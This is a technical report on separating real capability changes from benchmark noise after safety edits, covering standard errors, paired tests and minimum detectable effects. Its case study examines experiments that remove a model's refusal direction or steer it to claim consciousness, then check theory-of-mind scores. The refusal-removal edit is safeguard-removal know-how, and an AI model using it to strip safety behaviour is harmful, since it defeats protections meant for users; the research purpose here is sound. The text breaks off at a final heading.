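# Telling real capability change from benchmark noise after safety interventions

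## Why benchmark scores move, and the smallest change a test can detect

A safety edit is any change to an AI model meant to add, alter or, in an experiment, remove a safety behaviour, such as refusing to help with a crime. It can be further training, unlearning (training meant to erase particular knowledge), or a direct change to the model's weights or internal activations. A language model keeps all its abilities in one shared set of weights, so an edit aimed at one behaviour can disturb others. Developers therefore run the edited model on benchmarks in unrelated subjects, such as general knowledge, mathematics or common sense. A benchmark is a fixed set of scored questions or tasks, called items. Any change the edit causes in these other abilities is a side effect, which is harmful if the ability falls and beneficial if it rises.

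Researchers often call the capability a model loses through safety training the alignment tax. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) defines this loss as the model's average benchmark score before training minus its average afterwards, and counts any positive difference as damage, with no allowance for chance.

Papers that run this check usually conclude that the edit did not reduce capability, or even improved it. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026), which presents a safety finetuning method, reports changes of −3.15 to +0.69 percentage points across four models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects. On WinoGrande, a common-sense test, one of the four models gained 3.00 points. The paper describes most of these changes as "slight". *ReSI* (2026), which presents another safety-training method,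 reports that training "broadly" preserved reasoning and knowledge. For three of its four models, scores on the exam MMLU-Pro moved by −0.90 to +2.30 points, and scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, stayed level or rose. All of these comparisons are between single runs.

Words like "slight" and "broadly" don't show whether chance alone could have produced the numbers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks and found that 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) rightly notes that many comparisons therefore lack the analysis a strong claim needs, though this doesn't show that the reported differences are noise.

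### A score is an average over a sample of items

Suppose a model answers 124 of 200 questions correctly, scoring 62%. Another 200 equally good questions on the same subject would have given a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore treats the questions as a random sample from a very large, unseen population of possible questions. The evaluator wants to know the model's average score over that population. This is an idealisation, since Bean and colleagues found that only 17.1% of benchmarks used random sampling for even part of their items.

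Some evaluators care only about performance on the questions in the benchmark. The February 2026 *New Report* from NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on exactly these questions) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider set of similar questions). A developer who writes that an edit left mathematical ability intact is making a claim about generalized accuracy, and so has to account for chance in which questions the benchmark contains.

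The size of that luck follows from a short derivation. Score each item 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let p be the model's true accuracy. Since 1² = 1 and 0² = 0, the average squared score is also p, and the variance of one item's score is p − p², or p(1 − p). For independent items variances add, so the number of right answers out of N has variance N·p(1 − p). Dividing that number by N to get an accuracy divides the variance by N², which leaves p(1 − p)/N. The square root is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the score:

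SE = √( p(1 − p) / N )

The table gives values calculated from this formula at p = 0.5, where the error is largest.

| Items (N) | Standard error (points) | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.1 | ±17.9 |
| 70 | 6.0 | ±11.7 |
| 200 | 3.5 | ±6.9 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | ±3.1 |
| 14,000 | 0.4 | ±0.8 |

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes four times as many items. Accuracy has a smaller effect. At 90% accuracy, every standard error in the table would be two fifths smaller.

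Even these intervals are too narrow for small benchmarks, because they rely on the normal approximation, which holds well only for large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of small benchmarks in *Position* and found that at 100 items, a nominal 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. If a model gets every item right, the formula gives an error of zero, even on a test of 20 questions, which is too short to establish perfect accuracy. Bowyer et al. recommend Bayesian intervals or Wilson intervals, an older formula that avoids this problem.

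Related items add more noise. Miller recomputed the standard error for DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage, and found it was three times as large once he accounted for the correlation between questions on the same passage. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of each school mathematics problem from a template. Scores on 100 problems from 100 templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 points, compared with 9.2 for 100 problems from only 10 templates. About three quarters of the variation in success lay between templates, so a tenth variant of a template adds little information to the first nine. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software-repair tasks from 12 code repositories, where the standard deviation was 7.1 points for 40 tasks chosen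 at random and 9.0 for 40 tasks from just two repositories.

### Data noise, prediction noise and training noise

Language models usually pick their words with some randomness, so the same model can get an item right on one run and wrong on the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this variation prediction noise and separates it from data noise, which comes from the choice of items. The law of total variance splits a single model's variance exactly into the two. Write A for the model's score on a random item x with a random seed ε:

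Var(A) = Var_x( E_ε[A] ) + E_x( Var_ε[A] )

The first term, data variance, is how much the model's expected score differs from one item to another. The second, prediction variance, is how much its score on the same item varies from run to run, averaged over items.

In Miller's example, the model's chance of success is spread evenly across the items, from 0 to 1. The data part of the variance is then 1/12 and the prediction part is 1/6. They sum to 1/4, which is p(1 − p) at p = 0.5, so the standard errors in the table above already include both parts for a single run. If the evaluator averages K answers to each item, only the prediction part shrinks, to 1/(6K). Four answers per item halve the total variance, and collecting more can never remove more than two thirds of it.

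Prediction noise and noise from the choice of questions can each occur without the other. Wang imagines a test of 100 true-or-false questions on which model A gets 50 right and model B gets 52. Each model gives the same answers every time, so there is no prediction noise. But the number of right answers would still vary across possible sets of questions, with a standard deviation of 5, so a gap of 2 is too small to show that model B is better.

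Repeated runs on a fixed set of items show how much scores vary when the items stay the same. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that a single-run score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run chosen. The standard deviation stayed above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, the setting that is supposed to make a model always choose its most likely next word. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) ran one configuration 23 times on the 95 tasks of LiveMCPBench, a test of tool use, and got scores from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. Part of that variation came from the grader, a language model that rewrote its marking criteria on every run. For 95 items at the observed average score, the standard deviation calculated from the formula is only 4.7 points for data and prediction noise together. Some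 of the variation may therefore have come from factors that affected many tasks in the same run, although 23 runs are too few to establish that.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce prediction noise. Suppose a model's chances of success on a set of true-or-false items are spread evenly from 0 to 1. At temperature 0, the model always gets a given item right or always gets it wrong. The prediction variance disappears, but the data variance rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance is unchanged, and repeatedly sampling answers to the same items can no longer reduce any of it.

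Training adds a separate source of noise, because repeating the same edit with a different random seed produces a slightly different model with slightly different scores. Adding test items or sampling more answers does not reduce this noise, since both only measure one finished model more precisely. Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. On the question-answering set Natural Questions, more pairs differed significantly than chance in the items and answers would explain, while on the common-sense test HellaSwag, fewer did than expected. A significant change after an edit may therefore come from one training run rather than the method, which is why repeated training runs matter in the later discussion of unlearning.

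### Comparing two models on the same items

Measuring the effect of a safety edit means comparing two scores, the original model's and the edited model's. If the two models had answered different sets of items, their errors would be independent and their variances would add. With equal accuracies, the standard error of the difference would then be √2 times that of one score, or 5.0 points instead of 3.5 at 200 items.

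Normally, though, both models answer the same items, and the evaluator can compare them item by item. The variance of a paired difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance is positive when the two models tend to succeed and fail on the same items. Shared effects, such as an unusually hard set of questions, then cancel out of the difference between their scores. A model and its edited copy are about as closely related as two models can be. Bowyer and colleagues give models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard form of safety training, as a natural example of paired data.

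The formula is simpler with right-or-wrong scoring. Only discordant items, which one model gets right and the other gets wrong, contribute to the difference. If the edit changes a share g of all items from wrong to right and a share l from right to wrong, the algebra in Wang gives a difference of g − l, with a variance per item of g + l − (g − l)².

Suppose an edit to a model turns 40 right answers wrong and 20 wrong answers right on a 1,000-item benchmark, so accuracy falls from 50% to 48%. The paired standard error is 0.77 points, so the drop is 2.6 standard errors from zero and chance is an unlikely explanation. A reader who has only the two averages must use the unpaired standard error, 2.2 points, which makes the same drop less than one standard error. McNemar's test, which comes up again with the MMLU results, uses only the discordant items, which here are the 60 that changed from right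 to wrong or wrong to right.

A reader without item-level results can still roughly estimate the paired standard error of a difference. Wang found that, across many benchmarks and pairs of models, it is close to the ordinary standard error of one model's score when each model answers each item once. Pairing therefore typically removes the factor of √2. The reduction can be much larger for a model and a lightly edited copy, as the invented case shows.

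### The minimum detectable effect

A difference is conventionally called significant at the 5% level if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, because chance alone would produce a difference that large only one time in twenty. This rule applies to results already obtained. Someone planning a test, or judging whether a test could have detected a capability loss, also needs to know the smallest true difference the test would probably detect.

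Suppose the true difference is δ. The observed difference will scatter around δ with the same standard error, and it counts as a detection only if it clears the line at 1.96 standard errors. In a normal distribution 80% of the values lie above a point 0.84 standard deviations below the centre. So the test detects the difference 80% of the time if δ lies 0.84 standard errors beyond the line:

δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE(A − B) ≈ 2.8 × SE(A − B)

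This δ is the minimum detectable effect at 5% significance and 80% power, where power is the probability of detecting a difference that exists. It is about 1.4 times the observed difference needed for significance. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, half of all tests would miss it, because the observed difference falls below the true one half the time.

The next table compares the two quantities, again at p = 0.5. The paired columns use Wang's rule of thumb for single runs.

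| Items | Unpaired: needed for significance | Unpaired: minimum detectable effect | Paired: needed for significance | Paired: minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 25.3 | 36.1 | 17.9 | 25.6 |
| 70 | 16.6 | 23.7 | 11.7 | 16.7 |
| 200 | 9.8 | 14.0 | 6.9 | 9.9 |
| 1,000 | 4.4 | 6.3 | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| 14,000 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The difference between the columns matters most when a developer finds "no significant change". A paired test on 200 items would detect a true loss of 3 points only about one time in seven, so a null result is almost no evidence that the edit left capability intact. Small tests can also overstate the losses they detect. On those 200 items, a measured loss is significant only if it is at least 6.9 points, which is more than twice a true loss of 3 points.

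*Addition by Subtraction* describes both its 3.15-point fall on MMLU and its 3.00-point gain on WinoGrande as "slight". If the paper used the full MMLU test of about 14,000 questions, the fall is well beyond what the sampling of items and answers can explain, even without pairing. WinoGrande's usual test version has 1,267 items, which at p = 0.5 gives a threshold of about 2.8 points for a paired comparison and about 3.9 for an unpaired one. The gain lies between the two, so the published averages can't show whether it is more than sampling noise.

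Readers also can't tell whether a change is real from its size alone, because changes of similar size can be significant on one test and not on another. At OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, trained a model partly on health conversations, rewarding beneficial behaviour, and compared it with a baseline trained with the same amount of computing. The trained model scored 3.7 points higher on one misalignment test, but if there were no real difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time (p = 0.27). On a set of alignment questions, its 4.3-point gain was clearly significant even after correction for the number of tests. These tests measure the behaviour the training targeted rather than side effects, but the same statistics apply to both.

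Miller turns the formula round to ask how many items a benchmark needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

Here ω² is the data variance of the paired difference, σ_A² and σ_B² are the two models' prediction variances, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of answers per item. In Miller's example, which assumes no prediction noise, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 969 items, and he concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. He mistakenly sets ω² at 1/9. The variances of 1/12 and correlation of 0.5 that he assumes give 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24 = 1/12, which reduces the requirement to about 727 items. Leaving out prediction noise affects the result far more. With his own value of 1/6 for each prediction variance, the test needs about 3,600 items if each model answers each item once, and about 1,020 if each answers ten times. (The corrected figures are this report's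 calculations.) His advice of 1,000 items therefore still holds, but for models that sample their answers, it holds only if they answer each item many times.

Benchmark builders can calculate the minimum detectable effect once for all users. Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) did this for MedHELM, a suite of 35 medical benchmarks, using results from nine models. For each benchmark, they took the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences between two models, multiplied it by 2.8, divided by the square root of the number of items, and averaged the results over pairs of models. On a scale of 0 to 100, the minimum detectable effects range from 0.7 points for MedDialog, where models summarise conversations between doctors and patients, to 9.2 points for RaceBias, where they classify texts as racially biased or not. In their table, 23 of the 35 benchmarks have a minimum detectable effect of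 at least 3 points, and 10 of those have one of at least 5 points. A 4-point gap is therefore detectable on MedDialog but too small for RaceBias, so Bedi and colleagues are too general when they write that the table supports the significance of the differences they found between models. An edited model and its original would probably differ on fewer items than two models from rival companies, which would make these figures conservative for judging safety edits.

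### What repeated answers add

HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, illustrates the combined effect of pairing and averaging. A model that scores 50% on it has a standard error of about 4 points. Wang calculates how large a difference between two typical models must be to count as significant under each of four kinds of analysis. The last column, calculated for this report, gives the difference at 2.8 standard errors.

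| Analysis | Standard error of the difference | Needed for significance | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per item | 6 | 11 | 15 |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 4 | 8 | 11 |
| Paired, one answer per item | 4 | 8 | 11 |
| Paired, averaged answers | 1–2 | 2–4 | 3–6 |

The third column is the threshold for significance, although Wang's text calls it a minimum detectable difference. An experiment planned around 2 to 4 points would miss a true effect of that size about half the time.

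Pairing or averaging alone lowers the significance threshold by about 3 points, and using both lowers it by 7 to 9. This follows from the covariance term. Two models share the difficulty of the items, so pairing cancels much of the data noise. It doesn't reduce prediction noise, because the two models' random choices on an item are independent. Wang compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that prediction noise typically exceeds data noise after pairing. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the data standard error was typically less than half of the prediction standard error.

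The ratio was more extreme between two versions of a model trained from the same starting point and tested on SWE-bench Verified, a situation much like a safety edit. The data standard error was about a sixth of the prediction standard error. Averaging 36 answers per task divides the prediction error by √36, or 6, which makes it about equal to the data error. The combined error is then √2/6, or about 0.24, of the original, so the same 500 tasks can detect effects about a quarter as large.

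Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict this in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, but their estimate of what repetition can achieve is for a single model's score, not a paired comparison. They ran 16 models five times on 99 programming problems and calculated that even unlimited repetition would narrow the interval around a model's score by at most 23%, and by 14% for the median model. On average, a model got the same result on all five runs for 79.7% of problems, which leaves little run-to-run variation to average away. Most of the uncertainty in a single score comes from differences in difficulty between problems, and pairing removes much of that. Their low temperature of 0.3 also reduced prediction noise. When they compared two prompts on the same problems, with five runs each, they estimated the smallest detectable effect at about 5 points, compared with 14 under the rule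 of thumb for single runs on 99 items.

*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a power analysis of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified by Bjarnason and colleagues, in which detecting a gain of 2 points takes about 9 runs and detecting a gain of 1 point takes about 36. A standard deviation of 1.5 points per run reproduces both numbers, since (2.8 × √2 × 1.5 / 2)² is about 9 and halving the effect quadruples the count. That factor of four shows that the analysis counts only prediction noise, so its run counts suit claims about these 500 tasks. For claims about software repair in general, data noise also limits the smallest detectable change, and more runs can't reduce it.

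Repeating a test also doesn't help when there is no prediction noise to reduce. Many multiple-choice tests are scored from the model's probability for each option instead of a sampled answer, so a second run returns the same score. Low temperatures leave little prediction noise. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found that data noise dominated at temperature 0.2 and prediction noise at 0.8, while the total noise stayed about the same.

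An average over many answers can also move for reasons other than ability. In one of Wang's examples, model A answers every question correctly 60% of the time and model B 90% of the time. If each model instead gives its most frequent answer over many attempts, both score 100%. An edit that only makes a model more consistent could therefore raise its average score, and look like a side benefit, without enabling it to solve anything new. With enough answers per question, a steady difference of 60% against 61% also becomes statistically significant on only 100 questions, but significance doesn't show whether a one-point difference is large enough to matter.

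## Theory-of-mind scores after a refusal edit: one study, two sets of results

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want or feel. In humans, understanding one's own mental states is part of that ability, so training a chatbot to deny having a mind might also weaken its reasoning about other minds. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three small open models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The researchers removed the internal direction tied to refusing harmful requests and compared each edited model with the original. Because this edit removes a safety behaviour, a higher score afterwards would suggest that safety training had weakened the ability.

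The team published papers in March and July 2026. In both, they concluded that theory of mind survived the edit, and they found no significant change on any of the tests below. But the individual results differ a good deal between the papers, and three changed sign or fell to zero.

MoToMQA has true-or-false statements about short stories. Half the statements concern what characters think or feel, and the other half, a control, concern plain facts. HI-ToM has stories in which people move objects and mislead each other, followed by questions such as where one character thinks another believes the object is. SimpleToM has questions about what a person who lacks vital information will do next. The researchers also used 300 questions from MMLU.

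| Test | Items per model | March: change (SE) | March: minimum detectable effect | July: change (SE) | July: minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoToMQA, theory of mind | 70 | +2.38 (3.74) | 10.5 | −1.43 (2.3) | 6.5 |
| MoToMQA, factual | 70 | +3.81 (3.77) | 10.6 | +1.43 (2.0) | 5.5 |
| HI-ToM | 200 | −4.17 (2.52) | 7.1 | +0.17 (1.0) | 2.8 |
| SimpleToM | 400 | +0.75 (1.60) | 4.5 | not used | – |
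| MMLU | 300 | +2.11 (1.66) | 4.6 | 0.00 (0.9) | 2.5 |

All changes are in percentage points, averaged over the three models. The March standard errors were published, and the July ones are calculated from published confidence intervals. Each minimum detectable effect is 2.8 times the standard error.

The item counts, the models and the layers from which the team took the refusal direction are the same in both papers. The main difference seems to be the scoring. The March results above come from models that reasoned step by step before answering. Kim and colleagues describe the same procedure in the methods section of the July paper, but according to the note under the results table, the models answered without step-by-step reasoning and were scored by the probability they gave each option. Judging by the standard errors, the note is probably right.

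### Recovering a standard error from a p-value

In the main text of the July paper, each of these results appears only as a change and a p-value, which is common in published work. Altman and Bland (2011), in *How to obtain the confidence interval from a P value*, show how to get the missing uncertainty back. A p-value from a normal test corresponds to a particular distance from zero, measured in standard errors. Call that distance z. Then

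SE = |estimate| / z

The July result on MoToMQA has p = 0.539. In a normal distribution, 53.9% of values lie more than 0.614 standard deviations from the centre, so z = 0.614 and the standard error is 1.43 / 0.614 = 2.33 points. The 95% interval is then −6.0 to +3.1, which closely matches the supplement's −6.01 to +3.15. Altman and Bland also give a formula that approximates z without a table, but it is slightly off at p-values this large and gives 0.631 here.

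The method fails for MMLU, where the change was 0.00 and p was 1.00. An estimate of exactly zero has a p-value of 1 however many questions the test has, so these two numbers don't show how precise the estimate is. Only the interval in the supplement, −1.73 to +1.73, shows that the standard error was about 0.9.

Corrected p-values are more likely to mislead, because the standard errors calculated from them look reasonable. The March tables list q-values, which are p-values adjusted upwards for the number of tests. HI-ToM has a change of −4.17 and a q-value of 0.567. Putting 0.567 into the formula gives a standard error of 7.3, almost three times the published 2.52. The unadjusted p-value, calculated from the published standard error, is about 0.10, so the HI-ToM fall is the closest to a detectable effect in the March results, despite its high q-value.

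The adjustment is still needed for judging significance. In March, Llama-3-8B gained 17.1 points on the 70 items in the factual half of MoToMQA, with an unadjusted p-value of about 0.015. Because the table contains 20 such tests, one result like this could be due to chance, and its q-value is 0.317.

### How many answers changed

Both papers cluster their standard errors by model and question. This groups each model's answers to a question before and after the edit, and allows for correlated errors within the group instead of counting each answer as separate evidence. Because the design is balanced, this amounts to the paired comparison described in the previous section. Seventy questions and three models give 210 pairs, each showing a gain, a loss or no change.

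The published figures are precise enough to work back to the number of gains and losses. On MoToMQA in March, a change of +2.38% of 210 pairs means that gains exceeded losses by 5. The standard error gives the total. It first needs a small correction, because the usual clustered estimator, as MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, set out, multiplies the variance by

G(N − 1) / ((G − 1)(N − k))

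where G is the number of groups, N the number of observations and k the number of parameters in the regression. With 210 groups, 420 answers and 73 parameters (most of them one per question), the factor is 1.21, which makes the standard error about 10% larger than a plain paired one. Dividing that out leaves 3.40 points, and a paired standard error of 3.40 on 210 pairs requires 51 changed answers. The edit therefore coincided with 28 gains and 23 losses. The same calculation for each model separately gives 16, 25 and 10 changed answers, which also add up to 51.

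The next table gives the counts calculated this way for every test. The July column assumes that the team included the original model and both July edits in one regression, an assumption that reproduces the published intervals.

| Test | Pairs | March, with reasoning: gains / losses | March, without reasoning: gains / losses | July: gains / losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoToMQA, theory of mind | 210 | 28 / 23 | 19 / 26 | 9 / 12 |
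| MoToMQA, factual | 210 | 30 / 22 | 16 / 16 | 9 / 6 |
| HI-ToM | 600 | 83 / 108 | 59 / 47 | 16 / 15 |
| SimpleToM | 1,200 | 158 / 149 | 51 / 47 | not used |
| MMLU | 900 | 102 / 83 | 61 / 47 | 28 / 28 |

In March, with reasoning, 32% of the HI-ToM answers changed between right and wrong, compared with only 5% in July. Option probabilities don't vary from run to run, so the low July counts fit the note under the table. The plain paired standard errors give slightly smaller minimum detectable effects for March: 9.5 points on MoToMQA, 6.4 on HI-ToM and 4.2 on MMLU.

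Much of the March churn may therefore be prediction noise. Running the unedited models twice would show how many of the 191 changed HI-ToM answers come from noise alone.

The July figures are more precise, but they measure a model's immediate preference among the options, not its ability to work through a chain of nested beliefs. The edit could affect one without affecting the other. *HI-TOM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the benchmark, tested four models with and without step-by-step reasoning and found that reasoning changed overall accuracy by between −2.3 and +8.0 points. In the March paper, the edit's effect on HI-ToM also varies, from −4.17 with reasoning to +2.00 without it. The July result of +0.17 therefore can't settle whether the March fall was real, but repeating the March test with reasoning and more questions could.

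### Seventy statements about seven stories

All the standard errors so far treat questions as independent, which is doubtful for MoToMQA. The benchmark, from *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2026), has seven stories of about 200 words, on subjects such as workplace competition, marital infidelity and a death. Each story comes with ten theory-of-mind statements and ten factual ones, so the 70 theory-of-mind statements describe only seven social situations. If an edited model misreads one character's motives, it may get several statements about that story wrong.

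The design effect measures how much this costs. If each group has m items and the correlation between two items in the same group is r, the variance of the average is larger than under independence by the factor

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the number of independent items that would be equally informative. For one model on MoToMQA, m is 10. If r = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, and the 70 statements are equivalent to about 37 independent ones. If r = 1, scores on all the statements in a story would rise or fall together, and the 70 would be equivalent to 7.

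Some real values of r can be worked out from Miller's comparison of clustered and ordinary standard errors on three benchmarks. On RACE-H, a set of school reading tests with three or four questions per passage, clustering raised the standard error by 10%, which implies an r of about 0.09. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the increase was 88%, implying an r of about 0.28. On the reading test DROP, with about 16 questions per passage, the implied r is about 0.54. These are correlations in a single model's scores. In a paired comparison, r is the correlation between changes in scores, and it is probably lower because the difficulty of a story that is hard for both versions of a model cancels out. It won't be zero if the edit affects some situations more than others.

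The papers' results are also averages over three models that answer the same statements. If the edit makes a story harder for all three, the relevant group is the story's 30 pairs, not just its 10 statements. The table below shows the March minimum detectable effects for several assumed correlations, starting from the plain paired values. For HI-ToM, it assumes the 200 questions came as 40 complete stories with five questions each, or 15 pairs per story.

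| Correlation between changes in a story | MoToMQA (points) | HI-ToM (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5 | 6.4 |
| 0.05 | 14.9 | 8.4 |
| 0.1 | 18.8 | 10.0 |
| 0.2 | 24.8 | 12.5 |

Even a correlation of 0.05, which would be hard to notice, raises the MoToMQA figure by more than half. The published averages don't show which row applies.

HI-ToM's questions depend on each other even more. Each story has five questions, and each one after the first adds a level of belief to the question before it. He et al. report a stricter score that counts an answer as correct only if the model also got the easier questions about that story right.

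Clustering by model and question, as both papers do, accounts for the correlation between a model's two answers to the same question. It still assumes that the ten statements about a story are independent, and that the three models' changes on a given statement are too. MacKinnon and colleagues stress that the method depends on independence between clusters. Clustering by story would be the natural choice here. Miller's formula adds up the changes within each story and bases the standard error on how much those totals vary. With seven stories, the result would be rough, and MacKinnon and colleagues warn that clustered tests can be unreliable in finite samples and may reject the null hypothesis far too often. Adding stories would help much more than adding statements per story.

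The March paper gives an example of how much clustering the errors can matter. The researchers asked the models to rate, from 0 to 10, how far humans have minds, intentions and emotions, repeating each of three questions 100 times. After the edit, the average rating rose by 0.74. With errors clustered by model and question, the standard error was 0.32 and the q-value was 0.050. As a robustness check, the researchers fitted a second model that treated all 1,792 ratings as independent. It gave the same rise, but with a standard error of 0.10 and a q-value below 0.001. The standard error is smaller because the second model treats repeated answers to the same three questions as if they were answers to new questions.

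The same problem affects an earlier result on MoToMQA. In the 2024 preprint of the benchmark paper, GPT-4 scores 94.6% on one level of difficulty and 73.2% on the next, with p = 0.002. Each level has 14 statements, which the researchers presented in four formats and counted as 56. If a model's answers across the four formats correlate above about 0.5, the design effect exceeds 2.5 and the difference is no longer significant at the 5% level.

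Other evaluators already allow for this. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses several paraphrases of each question and estimates uncertainty by resampling whole questions, together with all their paraphrases.

### What "intact" can mean

Kim and colleagues describe theory of mind as "intact" after the refusal edit. Live Science's *Google scientists removed a critical 'consciousness safeguard' from AI models* goes further, reporting that the models' ability to infer human thoughts and intentions was "completely unaffected".

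The data do rule out a collapse. On MoToMQA, the original models averaged 78.6% in July, and guessing would score 50%. If the edit had destroyed the ability, the score would have fallen by nearly 29 points, but the largest loss within the July interval is 6.0 points. Allowing for a correlation of 0.1 within stories raises that limit to only about 10.5 points.

The July interval does include smaller losses, such as one of 6 points, which would remove about a fifth of the models' advantage over guessing. So "intact" on MoToMQA can mean that most of the ability remained, but not that the edit had no effect or a negligible one.

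HI-ToM supports a stronger statement about answers given without reasoning. It has 15 answer choices, so guessing gives about 6.7%, as *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) notes. The original models scored 40.5%. The July interval excludes losses greater than 1.8 points, or about 5% of the original models' advantage over guessing. Accounting for clustering would widen the interval somewhat. With reasoning, the March interval runs from a loss of 9.1 points to a gain of 0.8, so the data are compatible with either a substantial loss or no loss.

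These are also averages over three models, which can hide a loss in one of them. On MoToMQA in March, Llama-3-8B fell by 8.6 points while the two Gemma models rose by 10.0 and 5.7. None of these changes was significant. The minimum detectable effect for a single model was between 12.5 and 20 points, so the test could easily have missed a large loss in Llama-3-8B. Showing that scores were preserved would require an equivalence test, with the largest acceptable loss fixed in advance.

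### The evidence that the two abilities are separate

The case for separating theory of mind from mind attribution (the tendency to say that something has a mind) rests on both these null results and the same edit's large effects on mind attribution. In March, the models' ratings of their own minds rose by 2.07 on the 0-to-10 scale (standard error 0.29). Ratings for chatbots rose by 2.28, for other technology by 2.13 and for animals by 1.63, all with q-values below 0.001. In July, the models' average rating of their own minds rose from 2.17 to 4.77.

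These results are convincing even with only three to five questions per category. Self-ratings rose in all three models, and the rise is about seven standard errors from zero after clustering. The March theory-of-mind changes, with reasoning, were all within two standard errors of zero. MoToMQA and SimpleToM scores rose in some models and fell in others, although HI-ToM scores fell in all three. Because the edit changed self-ratings greatly and left theory-of-mind scores roughly where they were, it is good evidence that the two don't depend on each other completely. These data can't distinguish a modest dependence, enough to lower MoToMQA scores by a few points, from none.

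The team also compared Llama-3-8B's internal activations before and after instruction tuning, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant and includes its safety training. For each concept, they computed a direction in those activations, for example from the difference between correct and incorrect answers about characters' minds. They then measured each direction's cosine similarity to the direction for refusing harmful requests, on a scale from −1 (opposite) to +1 (identical). After tuning, the similarity had fallen by about 0.17 for mind attribution and changed by 0.001 (±0.020) for theory of mind.

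This null result is much more informative than the ones on accuracy, because its margin of error is small compared with the effect on mind attribution. As a control, the team also asked about physical properties of the same subjects, such as whether a robot is durable, and found no significant shift. So the change in mind attribution doesn't come simply from talking about robots or animals.

The statistical test treats the model's 32 layers as independent, but each layer builds on the output of the one before, so the true margin of error is wider. The theory-of-mind direction comes from MoToMQA, so it depends on the same seven stories. The angle between two directions also doesn't measure test performance. Llama-3-8B, the only model in this analysis, is also the one whose MoToMQA score fell by 8.6 points in March, although that drop reflects 11 losses and 5 gains, which could easily be chance.

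The July paper's second edit gives a reason for caution. The team added a direction that makes a model claim to be conscious, instead of removing the refusal direction. This raised self-ratings to 7.04 and lowered HI-ToM scores by 6.83 points (interval −10.1 to −3.5, p < 0.001). By the same calculation as before, the models lost 67 correct answers and gained 26. Clustering would make this result non-significant only if changes within a story had a correlation of at least about 0.23.

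Kim and colleagues acknowledge the exception in the note under the table. Yet the abstract says the shifts occurred "without impairing Theory of Mind capabilities", and the discussion repeats the claim for both edits. The fall in HI-ToM may have nothing to do with consciousness, since adding any strong signal to a model's activations can disrupt difficult reasoning. Adding a random direction of the same strength would test this explanation. The MMLU scores can't rule it out, because the team chose the strength of the edit partly by requiring MMLU accuracy to stay within 4 points of the original. On the evidence so far, the claim of intact theory of mind is reasonable for the refusal edit, within the limits of precision described above, but wrong for HI-ToM under the consciousness edit.

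### Did earlier models lose theory of mind?

In their discussion, Kim and colleagues say that the models they first tested all got worse at theory of mind when prevented from claiming to be conscious, and that this changed as newer models came out. They call the change an engineering accomplishment. If true, this would matter because it would mean the side effect was once real and better training removed it.

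The paper gives no scores for those earlier models, and regression to the mean is another possible explanation. Judging by the March standard errors, a single model tested on 70 statements has to lose roughly 9 to 14 points for the loss to be significant. When researchers notice a loss that large, part of it is probably luck, so the next model they test will tend to show a smaller one even if the training hasn't improved. This explanation would be less likely if many early models showed the loss independently, but the remark doesn't include the number of models.

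Checking whether the loss differs between earlier and later models would require the earlier models' names and their item-level answers, scored the same way as the later models' answers. A significant loss in an old model and a non-significant one in a new model would not be enough, because the difference between the two losses has to be tested directly. The standard error of that difference is about 1.4 times that of either loss alone.

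By a rough calculation, if about 24% of answers change after the edit, as on MoToMQA in March, detecting a 5-point loss in one model takes about 750 independent statements. Detecting a 5-point difference between the losses of two models takes about 1,500 per model. If each story has ten statements and their changes have a correlation of 0.1, that requirement rises to about 2,900 statements per model, or 290 stories, whereas MoToMQA has seven.

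## MMLU after a refusal edit and after a random edit

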